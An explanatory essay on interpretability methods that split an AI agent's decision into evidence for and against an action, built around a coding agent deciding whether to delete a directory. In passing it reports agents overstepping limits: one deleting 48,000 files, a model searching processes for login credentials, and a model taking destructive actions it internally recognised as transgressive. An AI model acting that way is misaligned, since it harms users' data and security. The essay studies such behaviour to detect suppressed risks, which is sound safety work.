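# Separating Evidence For and Against an Action When Explaining Agent Decisions

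## What it means for a factor to count for or against an action

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. At each step it either uses a tool, for example to run a command, edit a file, search the web or send an email, or does something else, such as replying in text. Researchers who want to explain why an agent chose an action often split the choice into factors and give each one a signed number, positive if the factor raised the action's score and negative if it lowered it. Very different sets of numbers can have the same sum, so readers who see only the sum can't distinguish an agent with hardly any inclination to act from one with a strong inclination that was outweighed by stronger factors against acting. Whether it is worth reporting the positive and negative totals separately depends on how a language model arrives at an action.

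### From logits to actions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An action is a sequence of tokens that this software recognises as a command.

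The first token often determines whether a model issues a command. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies models that open a tool call with a special marker, so whether they call a tool depends on whether the marker is the most probable first token. In the paper's selected pairs of prompts, changing one verb in the request, such as "write" to "discuss", switched the model from calling a tool to answering in text. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the marker's average logit was 32.28 after verbs like "write" and 25.11 after verbs like "discuss".

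A logit of 32.28 means nothing by itself. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits have no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out. What counts is the logit difference between one option and another. With two possible actions, and z for a logit, softmax reduces to

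P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_act − z_other))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of +2 gives 88%, and a difference of −4 gives 1.8%.

"The moment at which the agent picks" is a useful simplification, but when an agent reasons in text before it acts, hundreds of tokens can come between the request and the command. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations just before the first reasoning token. It predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool with a score above 0.9 in all four pairings of model and benchmark, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions got worse early in the reasoning and then recovered. The initial prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases, which leaves some room for the reasoning to matter.

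### Writing the score as a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer consists of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which processes the information at one position. Every head and every block adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Multiplying the final state of that vector by a fixed matrix yields the logits. Since the vector is a sum and the multiplication is linear, each logit is a sum as well:

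z_act = (one term per attention head) + (one term per feed-forward block) + (a term for the input token itself)

Each term is the amount by which one part of the model raises the action's score (an excitatory contribution) or lowers it (an inhibitory contribution). Subtracting a component's term for the rival token from its term for the action gives its contribution to the logit difference. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports these contributions for a model choosing between two labels. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66 to the difference, attention in layers 21 to 29 +0.14, and the late feed-forward blocks −0.11.

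The sum is exact, but it measures something narrow. Just before the logits, a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its size. This divisor depends on all the components, but the decomposition treats it as fixed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ignores normalisation altogether when it splits the first token's logit among spans of the prompt. A direct contribution is also credited to whichever component wrote to the stream last, which may be far from where the information entered.

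Tracing credit further back involves non-linear steps, where the effects of two inputs do not simply add. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) measured the error this causes by removing the ten parts with the largest contributions, one at a time, and comparing the predicted change with the actual one. In linear versions of the model, the predicted and actual changes agreed to numerical precision. With an MLP added, the ranking was still mostly right (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82), but the typical contribution was off by 43 to 48%. The estimates were still useful, since removing all ten top parts together divided the probability of the right token by about 40, while removing ten random parts did almost nothing. It therefore seems fair to describe the result as approximately a sum of the contributions.

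### Baselines, and ways to check a contribution

Attribution methods assign contributions to parts of a model or its input. These parts can be components, as above, tokens of the prompt, or features, which are directions or units in the model's activations that stand for recognisable concepts. Some methods give only unsigned scores. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes token attribution as one score per input token, signed only if the method distinguishes pushes up from pushes down.

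Every contribution is measured against a baseline, which is a reference input or activation. For example, the contribution of a "disk full" warning could be measured against no warning, a milder warning or an average prompt. In a linear model, a factor's contribution is its weight times the difference between its actual and baseline values, so a factor at its baseline contributes zero. Many methods also aim for completeness, which requires the contributions to add up to the change in output between the baseline and the actual input. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists completeness among the desirable properties of an attribution method. But completeness constrains only the total, so a change of −4 could be split into +1 and −5 or into +8 and −12.

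One way to check whether a contribution is real is ablation, which means switching off a part of the model to see what changes. Researchers can set the part's activation to zero, to its average over other prompts, or to its value on one other prompt, and these choices can give different answers. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing may push a model into states it never reaches in normal use. They also note that later components sometimes compensate for the missing part, which hides some of its effect.

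Steering strengthens or weakens a feature by adding or subtracting its direction during a run. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activation before other responses from the average activation before tool calls. Adding or subtracting multiples of this direction flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, while a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), however, steering activations produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction, even though the activations clearly showed how decisively an agent leaned towards an action.

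An attribution graph traces an output back through the model by mapping which active features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds such a graph by replacing the feed-forward blocks with a more interpretable substitute made of features, and by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of signed edges. When a model completed a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to basketball had positive edges to the logit for "basketball" and negative edges to the logit for "football". Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did.

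### Three agents and a full disk

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent finds a large directory it did not create. It can delete the directory or ask first. Such situations are ordinary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that instructions as simple as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, apparently by mistake.

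Let the score be the logit for deleting minus the logit for asking, with a baseline at which the two are equal. The instruction and the size of the directory raise the score, while the unknown owner and the risk of permanent loss lower it. The table gives the totals for three invented agents and what happens to each if its inhibition halves or its excitation doubles.

| Agent | Excitatory total | Inhibitory total | Net | Chance of deleting | If inhibition halves | If excitation doubles |
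|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −5 | −4 | 1.8% | 18% | 4.7% |
| B | +8 | −12 | −4 | 1.8% | 88% | 98% |
| C | 0 | −4 | −4 | 1.8% | 12% | 1.8% |

The net contribution is the excitatory total minus the size of the inhibitory total. The gross contributions are the two totals, reported separately. All three agents have a net contribution of −4, so each deletes the directory with probability 1/(1 + e^4), or about 1.8%. Knowing the gross contributions as well would not improve a prediction of this one decision.

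Agent B differs from the others in how much its opposing contributions cancel. Eight units of push toward deletion offset eight units of push against it, so the net is much smaller than either side. Only one unit cancels this way in agent A, and none in agent C.

The last two columns show why this might matter. Halving the inhibition, as might happen when a long session pushes the user's warnings far back in the context, makes agent B almost certain to delete the directory, while A and C probably still ask. Doubling the excitation, perhaps through a more urgent request, also makes B delete the directory but has no effect on C, which has no excitation to double.

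These columns assume a particular kind of change. If a new consideration adds 3 to the score, all three agents move to −1 and a 27% chance of deleting, and the net is enough to predict that. The gross contributions are useful only when a change scales one side or removes a particular piece of it, and whether real changes to prompts and models work that way is an empirical question. The choice of baseline is also a reason for caution. If all of agent C's inhibition is removed, it deletes half the time even though nothing drives it to delete, only because the chosen baseline makes both options equally likely.

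Halving the inhibition is an example of disinhibition, which means promoting an action by weakening something that was holding it back. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in a real model. Features that represent "can't answer" promote declining a question, and features for well-known people and things suppress them, so a familiar name promotes an answer by suppressing the "can't answer" features. A tally of direct contributions at the output would show only a smaller inhibitory total, whereas a method that traced the effect back to the prompt would count the name as an excitatory contribution. Attribution graphs can omit the suppressed features entirely, because by default they display only active ones.

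### Against the action, or just not for it

A low score for deletion can come from a note in the directory that forbids removing it, which is evidence against the action. It can also come from the lack of a request to free up space, which is a missing reason for the action. The sign of a contribution does not always distinguish the two. If the baseline prompt contains such a request, a prompt without one gets a negative contribution for the omission, even though nothing in it opposes deletion.

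Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a feature for "unsafe and risky code" that could make a bad action rarer when steered in either direction. In one recorded session, the model had searched the machine's running processes for login credentials. When the researchers steered the feature downwards, the search became rarer because the model pursued its task by ordinary means and the idea never came up. Moderate upward steering also made the search rarer, but because the model flagged the task as unsafe and declined. In some other settings, moderate upward steering first made the bad action more frequent, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic's interpretation is that the feature carries both the idea of the transgression and a negative connotation, so whether it counts for or against the action depends on how active it is.

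Representing an action as wrong does not necessarily restrain a model, either. In the system card for its later model Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. Only an intervention could establish whether that awareness counted against the actions but was outweighed, or did not count against them at all.

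A reason against an action and a reason for a rival action can have different effects when there are more than two options. With two options, lowering the logit for deleting by 4 has the same effect as raising the logit for asking by 4. If the agent can also move the directory to an archive, and all three logits start equal, lowering "delete" by 4 leaves its probability at 0.9% and splits the rest evenly between asking and archiving. Raising "ask" by 4 instead leaves "delete" at 1.8%, but the agent now asks 96% of the time and hardly ever archives. The logit difference between two options doesn't distinguish these cases, and a component can even contribute positively to it by lowering both logits, as long as it lowers the rival's more.

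A single component can count for some actions and against others. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined attention heads in a model that places digits in a grid under row, column and box constraints. If a digit is already present in a column, one head lowers that digit's logit for every cell in the column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns. Looking at each option's logit separately reveals both effects, though a logit is meaningful only in comparison with those of the other options.

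This raises the question of when an explanation of an agent's decision should give the excitatory and inhibitory totals separately. Dejl and colleagues favour separating them, arguing that important factors are otherwise hidden. With agents, another concern is that agent B's restraint may fail under conditions that don't affect agent C, and the net alone makes a suppressed behaviour look like one that was never there. The argument against separating them is that the decision itself determines only the net. The totals also depend on the baseline, the method and how finely the analyst divides the model, so the +8 and −12 may reflect the analyst's choices as much as the agent.

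## How a net score hides opposed contributions, and methods that keep them apart

Adding Agent B's +8 and −12 hides both numbers, and an analyst can avoid this by keeping them separate. But opposed contributions can also cancel before the analyst has two numbers to add. They can cancel inside a single unit of the model, between the routes by which one component affects the output, or in an average over many prompts. Some methods avoid the cancellation by taking absolute values, but this discards the signs.

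### Cancellation inside a single unit

Each unit (or neuron) in a feed-forward block adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative sums into zero. Dejl and colleagues use a medical example to show what this does to attribution. A unit that helps to predict heart attacks computes

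y = ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ is 1 if the patient has chest pain, and x₂ is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. For a patient with both symptoms, the sum is −0.1 and the output is 0.

Many attribution methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. A slight change to either symptom leaves the sum negative and the output at 0, so the gradient and both symptoms' scores are zero, even though the output would have been 0.9 without x₂. These scores still satisfy completeness, because the output is 0 both for this patient and at a baseline of no symptoms. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, also gives zero, since the sum is negative all along that line.

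The scores vanish only because the unit is off. If the weight on chest pain were 1.2, the sum would be +0.2, and multiplying each input by its gradient would give +1.2 and −1. Gradient-based methods therefore miss conflicts in which inhibition switches the unit off, which is a problem when looking for suppressed behaviours. Logits have no such threshold, so these methods would still recover agent B's totals at the output. But if part of the push toward deletion runs through an earlier unit that another input has switched off, a gradient-based method leaves that part out, and the +8 is too low.

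Dejl and colleagues estimate how many neurons are in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. They count neurons that were inactive despite having non-zero inputs. On average, these made up 49% of neurons in multilayer perceptrons, which have only feed-forward layers, and 30% in small transformers for tabular data. The count is a proxy, because a neuron can also be inactive when all of its inputs push it down, though this is probably rare when there are many inputs of mixed sign.

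### Direct and indirect effects

A component's output affects the logits directly through the residual stream, but later layers also use that output, and their effect on the logits can oppose the direct one. Activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces a component's value with its value from another prompt, measures the total effect. It takes a separate run for every component, and a 70-billion-parameter model processing 1,024 tokens can have 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

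Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all of these effects at once by multiplying each component's change in activation by the gradient. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) examined when this shortcut fails in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 12 billion parameters. One kind of failure occurs when a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9.5, for a true total of +0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, one twentieth of the true total. Analysts usually check only the components with the largest estimates, so they would probably miss this neuron.

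The proposed repair, GradDrop, works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and set the gradient that flows through its output to zero, which removes every route through that layer.
2. Recompute the estimate for all components.
3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Add up the absolute values of the estimates for each component, and divide by the number of layers minus one.

In an 11-layer model where a neuron's whole indirect effect runs through one later layer, suppose that dropping that layer leaves an estimate of 10, dropping the neuron's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any of the other nine leaves 0.025. The final score is about 1.02, which is twice the true effect but large enough to put the neuron on the list for checking. Activation patching can then correct the score.

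Kramár and colleagues tried this on a prompt in which Pythia-12B had to name the country of Barcelona, with Beijing as the replacement. Among the missed neurons that GradDrop most clearly recovered, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The median ratio was 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. At a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect offset more than 90% of the direct one. A third recovered neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains that case too, it must have occurred between different indirect routes.

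In a similar test on attention components, most of the improvement over AtP came from a fix for attention weights so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient nearly vanishes, rather than from correcting near-cancellation. GradDrop also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because near-cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts.

GradDrop is a better way to find components with a sizeable net effect, but it doesn't measure gross contributions. A neuron with direct and indirect effects of exactly +10 and −10 has a total effect of zero, so it scores as unimportant under activation patching, and a more accurate approximation wouldn't change that. Reporting both sides would mean keeping the direct and indirect effects as two signed numbers. This is feasible because direct effects take little compute to calculate for every component, and subtracting the direct effect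 from the total gives the indirect effect.

### Averages over prompts, and absolute values

Researchers often average a component's effect over many prompts to learn what it does in general. Suppose a component adds 3 to the deletion score when a directory holds temporary files and subtracts 3 when the directory holds documents. Its average effect over an equal mix of the two is zero.

Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio. If I is the component's signed effect on one prompt pair, then

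cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of I| / sum of |I|

The ratio is 0 if the effect always has the same sign and 1 if the positive and negative effects cancel completely, as they do here. Such cancellation was frequent across 120 prompt pairs in which the model had to name the person receiving a drink.

The component in the example pushes in only one direction on any given prompt, so no single decision involves a conflict like the one inside agent B. A high ratio across prompts shows that the component's role depends on context, but it can't show that something suppressed an agent's inclination.

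Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that they don't miss components whose positive and negative estimates would cancel. They acknowledge that the sign may be of interest but deliberately leave it out because they want to measure how much a component matters. Ameisen and colleagues take a similar step with attribution graphs. A full graph is too large to read, so they prune it by ranking nodes by their influence on the output, which they compute from the absolute values of the edges.

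Taking absolute values removes the direction of each contribution but keeps its size. Pruning therefore keeps a strongly inhibitory feature as readily as a strongly excitatory one, and the remaining edges still have their signs. A feature with two equally strong routes to the output, one for the action and one against it, gets a high influence score, whereas a signed sum would give zero. However, a reader may mistake influence for support. Agent B's contributions total 20 in absolute size, but so do those of an agent with +20 for deletion and nothing against it, which would delete the directory almost every time.

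### Two older methods that separate the signs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, starts with the output value and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. A variant called LRP-αβ treats the positive and negative inputs as separate groups. In the form given by *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), and leaving aside biases, a unit with score R passes on

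- α·R to its positive inputs, divided according to their sizes
- −β·R to its negative inputs, divided in the same way

where α − β = 1, so that the total stays at R.

Suppose a unit receives +12 and −8 and outputs 4. With the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1, LRP-αβ assigns 8 to the positive inputs and −4 to the negative inputs. It assigns the same scores to a unit that receives +5 and −1, which also outputs 4, even though far less cancelled. The rule separates positive from negative inputs, but the analyst's choice of α and β determines how large each total is. It also assigns zero to the inputs of a unit that is off, so both symptoms in the heart-attack example still score zero.

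DeepLIFT RevealCancel (2017) does detect that conflict. It groups a unit's inputs into positive and negative, and averages each group's effect over the two orders in which the groups can be added. Adding chest pain first raises the output by 0.9, and adding the other symptom then lowers it by 0.9. If the other symptom is added first, neither has any effect. The averages are +0.45 and −0.45. This is a simple version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a result among its contributors by averaging each one's effect over all possible orders. Dejl and colleagues object that RevealCancel understates the conflict, ignores the constant terms (biases) that networks add to their sums, and has no version for transformers.

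### How CAFE keeps two running totals

Dejl and colleagues call their own method Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations, or CAFE. It rests on a definition of conflict that does not depend on any attribution method. Take two sets of inputs, C and C′, and compute

- the effect of adding C when C′ is already present
- the effect of adding C′ alone, with C at its baseline

C counteracts C′ if these effects have opposite signs, and the magnitude of the counteraction is the smaller of their absolute values. The sets conflict if either counteracts the other, and the magnitude of the conflict is the larger of the two counteractions.

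In the heart-attack unit, chest pain alone raises the output by 0.9, and adding the other symptom lowers it by 0.9, so the conflict has a magnitude of 0.9. The relation is not symmetric, because the other symptom alone leaves the output at 0, so there is nothing for chest pain to counteract. For agent B, the excitatory factors alone raise the score by 8, and the inhibitory factors then lower it by 12, so the magnitude is 8, which equals the amount that cancels.

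An attribution method hides a conflict if it gives the counteracted inputs a total score of zero, or gives the two sides scores that do not have opposite signs. It underreports the conflict if the score is smaller than the conflict's magnitude.

To avoid both errors, CAFE carries a positive total s⁺ and a negative total s⁻ through the network, both as non-negative numbers. An input above its baseline starts with the difference in s⁺, and an input below its baseline starts with it in s⁻. At each linear step, the totals become

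new s⁺ = s⁺·W⁺ + s⁻·W⁻ + b⁺

new s⁻ = s⁺·W⁻ + s⁻·W⁺ + b⁻

where W⁺ stands for the positive weights, W⁻ for the sizes of the negative weights, and b⁺ and b⁻ for the positive and negative biases. Something that lowers an inhibitory unit passes through a negative weight and ends up in s⁺, so CAFE counts disinhibition as excitation.

The non-linear steps are harder because the effect of the positive inputs depends on the negative ones. CAFE mixes two results. "Linear flows" divide only the change that occurred, while "peak flows" also include the effects that each side would have had if the other had not cancelled them.

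The paper illustrates this with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The unit receives +0.5 and −1.5, which sum to −1, and its output falls from 0 to −0.16. The linear flows use the slope of the straight line between these two points, 0.16, and give 0.08 to the positive side and 0.24 to the negative side. The peak flows reflect that +0.5 alone would have raised the output by 0.35. CAFE adds this cancelled effect to both the positive side and the negative side, which cancelled it, so the difference between the sides stays correct. It adds a further 0.06 to each side because, in GELU's dip, moving from −1 to −1.5 raises the output slightly.

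A constant c between 0 and 1 sets the mixture, with c = 0 using only linear flows and c = 1 only peak flows. The formulas give the following totals for this unit.

| c | Positive total | Negative total | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.56 | −0.16 |

The net score does not change with c, but the positive total is five times as large at c = 1 as at c = 0. Users choose c, and Dejl and colleagues recommend 0.5 for users with no preference. Gross contributions from CAFE are therefore hard to interpret unless the report gives both c and the baseline.

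Once the totals reach the output, a backward pass divides them among the inputs. Every input gets both a positive and a negative score. The biases also get a pair, which makes it possible to spot predictions that hardly depend on the input. The conflict score is the smaller of the summed positive and summed negative scores, which would be 8 for agent B. The whole procedure takes about as long as an ordinary gradient-based method.

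### Where CAFE misses a conflict or invents one

Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE satisfies completeness for every value of c. With c = 1 and a baseline of zero, they also prove that it never hides or underreports a conflict inside a single unit of a ReLU multilayer perceptron. The second proof does not extend to the network as a whole.

CAFE can fail even within one unit when the unit uses other activation functions. A GELU unit that receives −2 and −5 outputs almost exactly 0, so CAFE assigns no effect to either input. But −2 alone would have lowered the output to −0.05, and adding −5 moves the sum past the dip in the GELU curve, which brings the output back to almost 0.

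The opposite error is more troubling when looking for suppressed behaviours. One example in the paper is a tiny network that computes ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)). The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one never receives a positive input, and the output is 0 for every x. At x = 1, however, CAFE with c = 1 gives the input a score of +1 and the bias a score of −1. At each unit, the method calculates what the positive side would do on its own, without checking whether the earlier layers could ever produce that situation. An analyst who read these scores as evidence of a suppressed behaviour would be describing a behaviour that the network cannot produce.

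The linear rule can cause the same problem even in a network without non-linear functions. Suppose a network copies an input x into two units and then subtracts one from the other. Its output is always x − x = 0. At x = 1, the rule adds 1 to both the positive and negative totals, and the conflict score is 1. By the paper's definition there is no conflict, since a feature cannot conflict with itself.

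### How well CAFE predicts a model's behaviour

On artificial data with known conflicts, CAFE with c = 1 performed best in every experiment. On real data, the main test was infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts the change in output when the inputs are altered, so lower is better. The table shows results for multilayer perceptrons on seven standard datasets, using the smaller of two alteration sizes. The scales differ between rows, so values can only be compared within a row.

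| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling | CAFE, c = 0 | CAFE, c = 0.5 | CAFE, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12.01 | 11.92 | 12.85 | 11.94 | 12.06 |
| HELOC (home credit) | 13.81 | 12.39 | 14.52 | 11.89 | 12.13 |
| Adult (income) | 27.578 | 27.598 | 27.554 | 27.549 | 27.552 |
| German (credit) | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Titanic (survival) | 4.82 | 5.17 | 4.93 | 4.82 | 5.26 |
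| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.16 | 2.50 |
| Covertype (forests) | 618.00 | 577.80 | 616.77 | 605.52 | 617.01 |

CAFE with c = 0.5 matched or beat every method of similar speed. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 reduced the error by 18% on HELOC but made practically no difference on Adult and German. Shapley sampling, which runs the model on many altered inputs and is more than ten times slower, did slightly better than CAFE on COMPAS and clearly better on Covertype.

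Counting cancelled effects in full was often worse than counting half of them. On Titanic and MIMIC-IV, counting them in full (c = 1) gave larger errors than ignoring them (c = 0). Dejl and colleagues suggest that conflicts in real data are more complex, which makes the scores that capture them noisier.

The results for transformers are weaker. CAFE with c = 0.5 beat methods of similar speed on five of the same seven datasets, but cancelled effects seem to explain little of this. With the smaller alterations, raising c from 0 to 0.5 never reduced the error by more than about 2%, and it slightly increased the error on four datasets. On German, for example, the error was 0.96 for Integrated Gradients, 0.88 for CAFE with c = 0 and 0.89 for CAFE with c = 0.5. CAFE's advantage on German must come from something else in the method, perhaps its cap on implausibly large scores.

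To compare CAFE with methods that give one score per input, Dejl and colleagues subtracted each input's negative score from its positive score. They showed that keeping the two scores separate during the calculation can produce a better net score. They did not test whether people understand a model better when they see both totals, and they call for user studies to find out.

Their experiments with unfamiliar inputs come closer to showing a use for the conflict score itself. They trained an image classifier on pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, in which both digits indicated the correct label. They then replaced the lower digit with either a picture of clothing, which removed a source of support, or a random digit, which often added support for a different label. The classifier's highest logit fell by a similar amount in both cases, but the random digits tended to increase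 the conflict score more.

This is the difference between a missing reason and an opposing one, which here could be seen in the gross totals but not in the net score. In a simpler test with two artificial features, the conflict score likewise rose when features that normally agreed stopped agreeing, and fell when one feature was missing. Dejl and colleagues describe this part of their work as largely exploratory.

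### Positive and negative parts in image models

Netting within a component would do little harm if most components pushed in only one direction. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) offers evidence on this from ResNet-50, an image classifier. Its layers consist of channels that each detect one pattern at every position in the image. The researchers used Integrated Gradients to calculate each channel's contribution at each position to the top logit, then added up the positive and negative contributions separately.

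In early layers, the two sums were strongly correlated across channels, so channels that contributed strongly to the answer in some places also contributed strongly against it in others. This correlation weakened with depth. Melander and colleagues propose one possible explanation: neighbouring parts of an image have similar edges and textures, and early channels need both signs to remove this redundancy, as some cells in the retina do. They also point out that a very active unit can inhibit the output, which its activation alone does not show.

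Netting contributions across a whole channel would therefore hide more in early layers than in late ones. CODEC, the method of Melander and colleagues, does some of this netting. It first adds up each channel's contributions over all positions, so any opposed contributions within a channel cancel. It then groups channels that act together by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few recurring patterns, on these sums. The resulting groups are still useful for intervention. For instance, removing the 2% of channels most important for recognising black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

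*Playing the Network Backward* describes attribution as a game in which two players trace a path from the output back to the input. Each negative weight on the path passes the turn to the opponent. For a positive input, a path with an even number of negative weights adds to the positive total, and a path with an odd number adds to the negative total, so inhibiting an inhibitor counts as excitation. The paper proves that in ReLU networks, the ordinary gradient and the LRP-αβ score each equal one non-negative total minus another. These standard attributions can therefore be split exactly into two sides without changing the net score.

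But an exact split does not necessarily recover a suppressed contribution. In this game a path ends when it reaches an inactive unit, so any contribution suppressed by that unit is missing from both totals. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) uses a related decomposition that keeps such units. If p and n are the positive and negative totals entering a ReLU unit, the unit passes on the larger of p and n as the positive part and n as the negative part. The difference between the two parts always equals the unit's real output. For the heart-attack unit, where p is 0.9 and n is 1, this method passes on 1 as each part, while the game passes on nothing.

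| Method | Positive part | Negative part | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LRP-αβ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Playing the Network Backward* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RevealCancel | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| *Hidden Monotonicity* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All of them agree on the net and are consistent with what the unit did.

The case study in *Playing the Network Backward* evaluates net attribution maps for images, so it does not help to choose between methods that keep opposed contributions apart. On a vision transformer, a tuned version of LRP-αβ placed 71% of its attribution on the object in the picture, compared with 64% for the best existing method. Established LRP rules did better when the researchers instead erased the pixels rated most important and measured how far the model's score fell.

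It is uncertain how well these results carry over to large language models. The tests of CAFE used small networks and mostly tabular data, those of the game-theoretic method used images, and those of CODEC used images and models of the retina. The Pythia experiments used language models, but these were small by current standards, and the experiments recorded only the size of each effect.

Depth may be a more serious obstacle for CAFE than speed, because its two totals never offset each other at a linear step. In a network with dozens of layers and weights of mixed sign, both totals can grow much faster than their difference, and much of the reported conflict could come from terms that simply cancel, as in x − x. Attention is another difficulty, because *Playing the Network Backward* treats attention patterns as fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their graphs. If a warning restrains an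 agent by drawing attention away from the deletion request, neither total includes that effect.

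## Whether the split is a fact about the model or about the method

For the heart-attack unit, the methods compared above give a positive part anywhere from 0 to 1, yet all of them give a net of 0. Someone who doubts that gross contributions are worth reporting can build an argument on this:

1. The model's output, compared with its output at the baseline, fixes the net contribution.
2. The excitatory and inhibitory totals also depend on how the analyst divides the model into units.
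3. Nothing about the model makes one division the right one.

If the premises hold, agent B's +8 and −12 describe a method of analysis, and only the −4 describes the agent. The first two premises are arithmetic and hold for any method that satisfies completeness, but the third is worth disputing.

### Merging and splitting units

Write c_i for the contribution of unit i. The gross contributions are

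P = sum of max(c_i, 0)

N = sum of max(−c_i, 0)

and the net is P − N. If an analyst merges a unit that contributes +a with one that contributes −b, the merged unit contributes a − b. P and N both fall by the smaller of a and b, and the net stays the same. The table shows every way of grouping three units that contribute +5, −4 and +1.

| Grouping | Contributions | P | N | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
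| All separate | +5, −4, +1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| First and second merged | +1, +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second and third merged | +5, −3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| First and third merged | +6, −4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All merged | +2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the first two units merged, nothing seems to count against the action. Splitting a unit can add any amount of apparent evidence against it. For example, an analyst could describe a unit that contributes +1 as two units that contribute +101 and −100. Nobody would accept that division, but the arithmetic allows it, so rejecting it requires some other reason.

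The split into evidence for and against is unique once the units are chosen. A signed measure here assigns each set of units the sum of their contributions, which can be positive or negative. By the Jordan decomposition theorem, a signed measure can be written in exactly one way as the difference of two non-negative measures that don't overlap, meaning that no unit counts towards both. This decomposition is also minimal, since any other pair of non-negative measures with the same difference adds an equal amount to both sides. An analyst who keeps the three units separate must therefore get 6 and 4. But the theorem doesn't determine which units to use. If the analyst merges the first two, the unique split is 2 and 0.

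### The baseline and the contrast

A feature with weight 3 and value 1 contributes 3 × (1 − 0) = +3 if the baseline is 0, and 3 × (1 − 2) = −3 if the baseline is 2. Dejl and colleagues prove that two features of a linear model conflict only if their contributions, measured this way, have opposite signs. A second feature that contributes +2 therefore agrees with the first when the first's baseline is 0 and conflicts with it when that baseline is 2.

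In this example the net also changes, from +5 to −1, so the example is as much of a problem for net explanations as for gross ones. A small variation changes only the gross totals. Suppose two inputs both equal 1 and both have weight 3. If both baselines are 1, each input contributes 0. If the baselines are 0 and 2, the inputs contribute +3 and −3. The model's output is 6 at either pair of baselines, so the net is 0 in both cases, but only the second analysis shows a conflict.

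The baseline matters in real models as well. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B while it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing these neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53.

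Both results are correct. The model depends on the signal these neurons carry, but the signal is not specific to Paris. An agent could carry a similar constant signal in favour of caution. That signal would be a large inhibitory contribution to every decision when measured against zero, but would contribute nothing when measured against another prompt.

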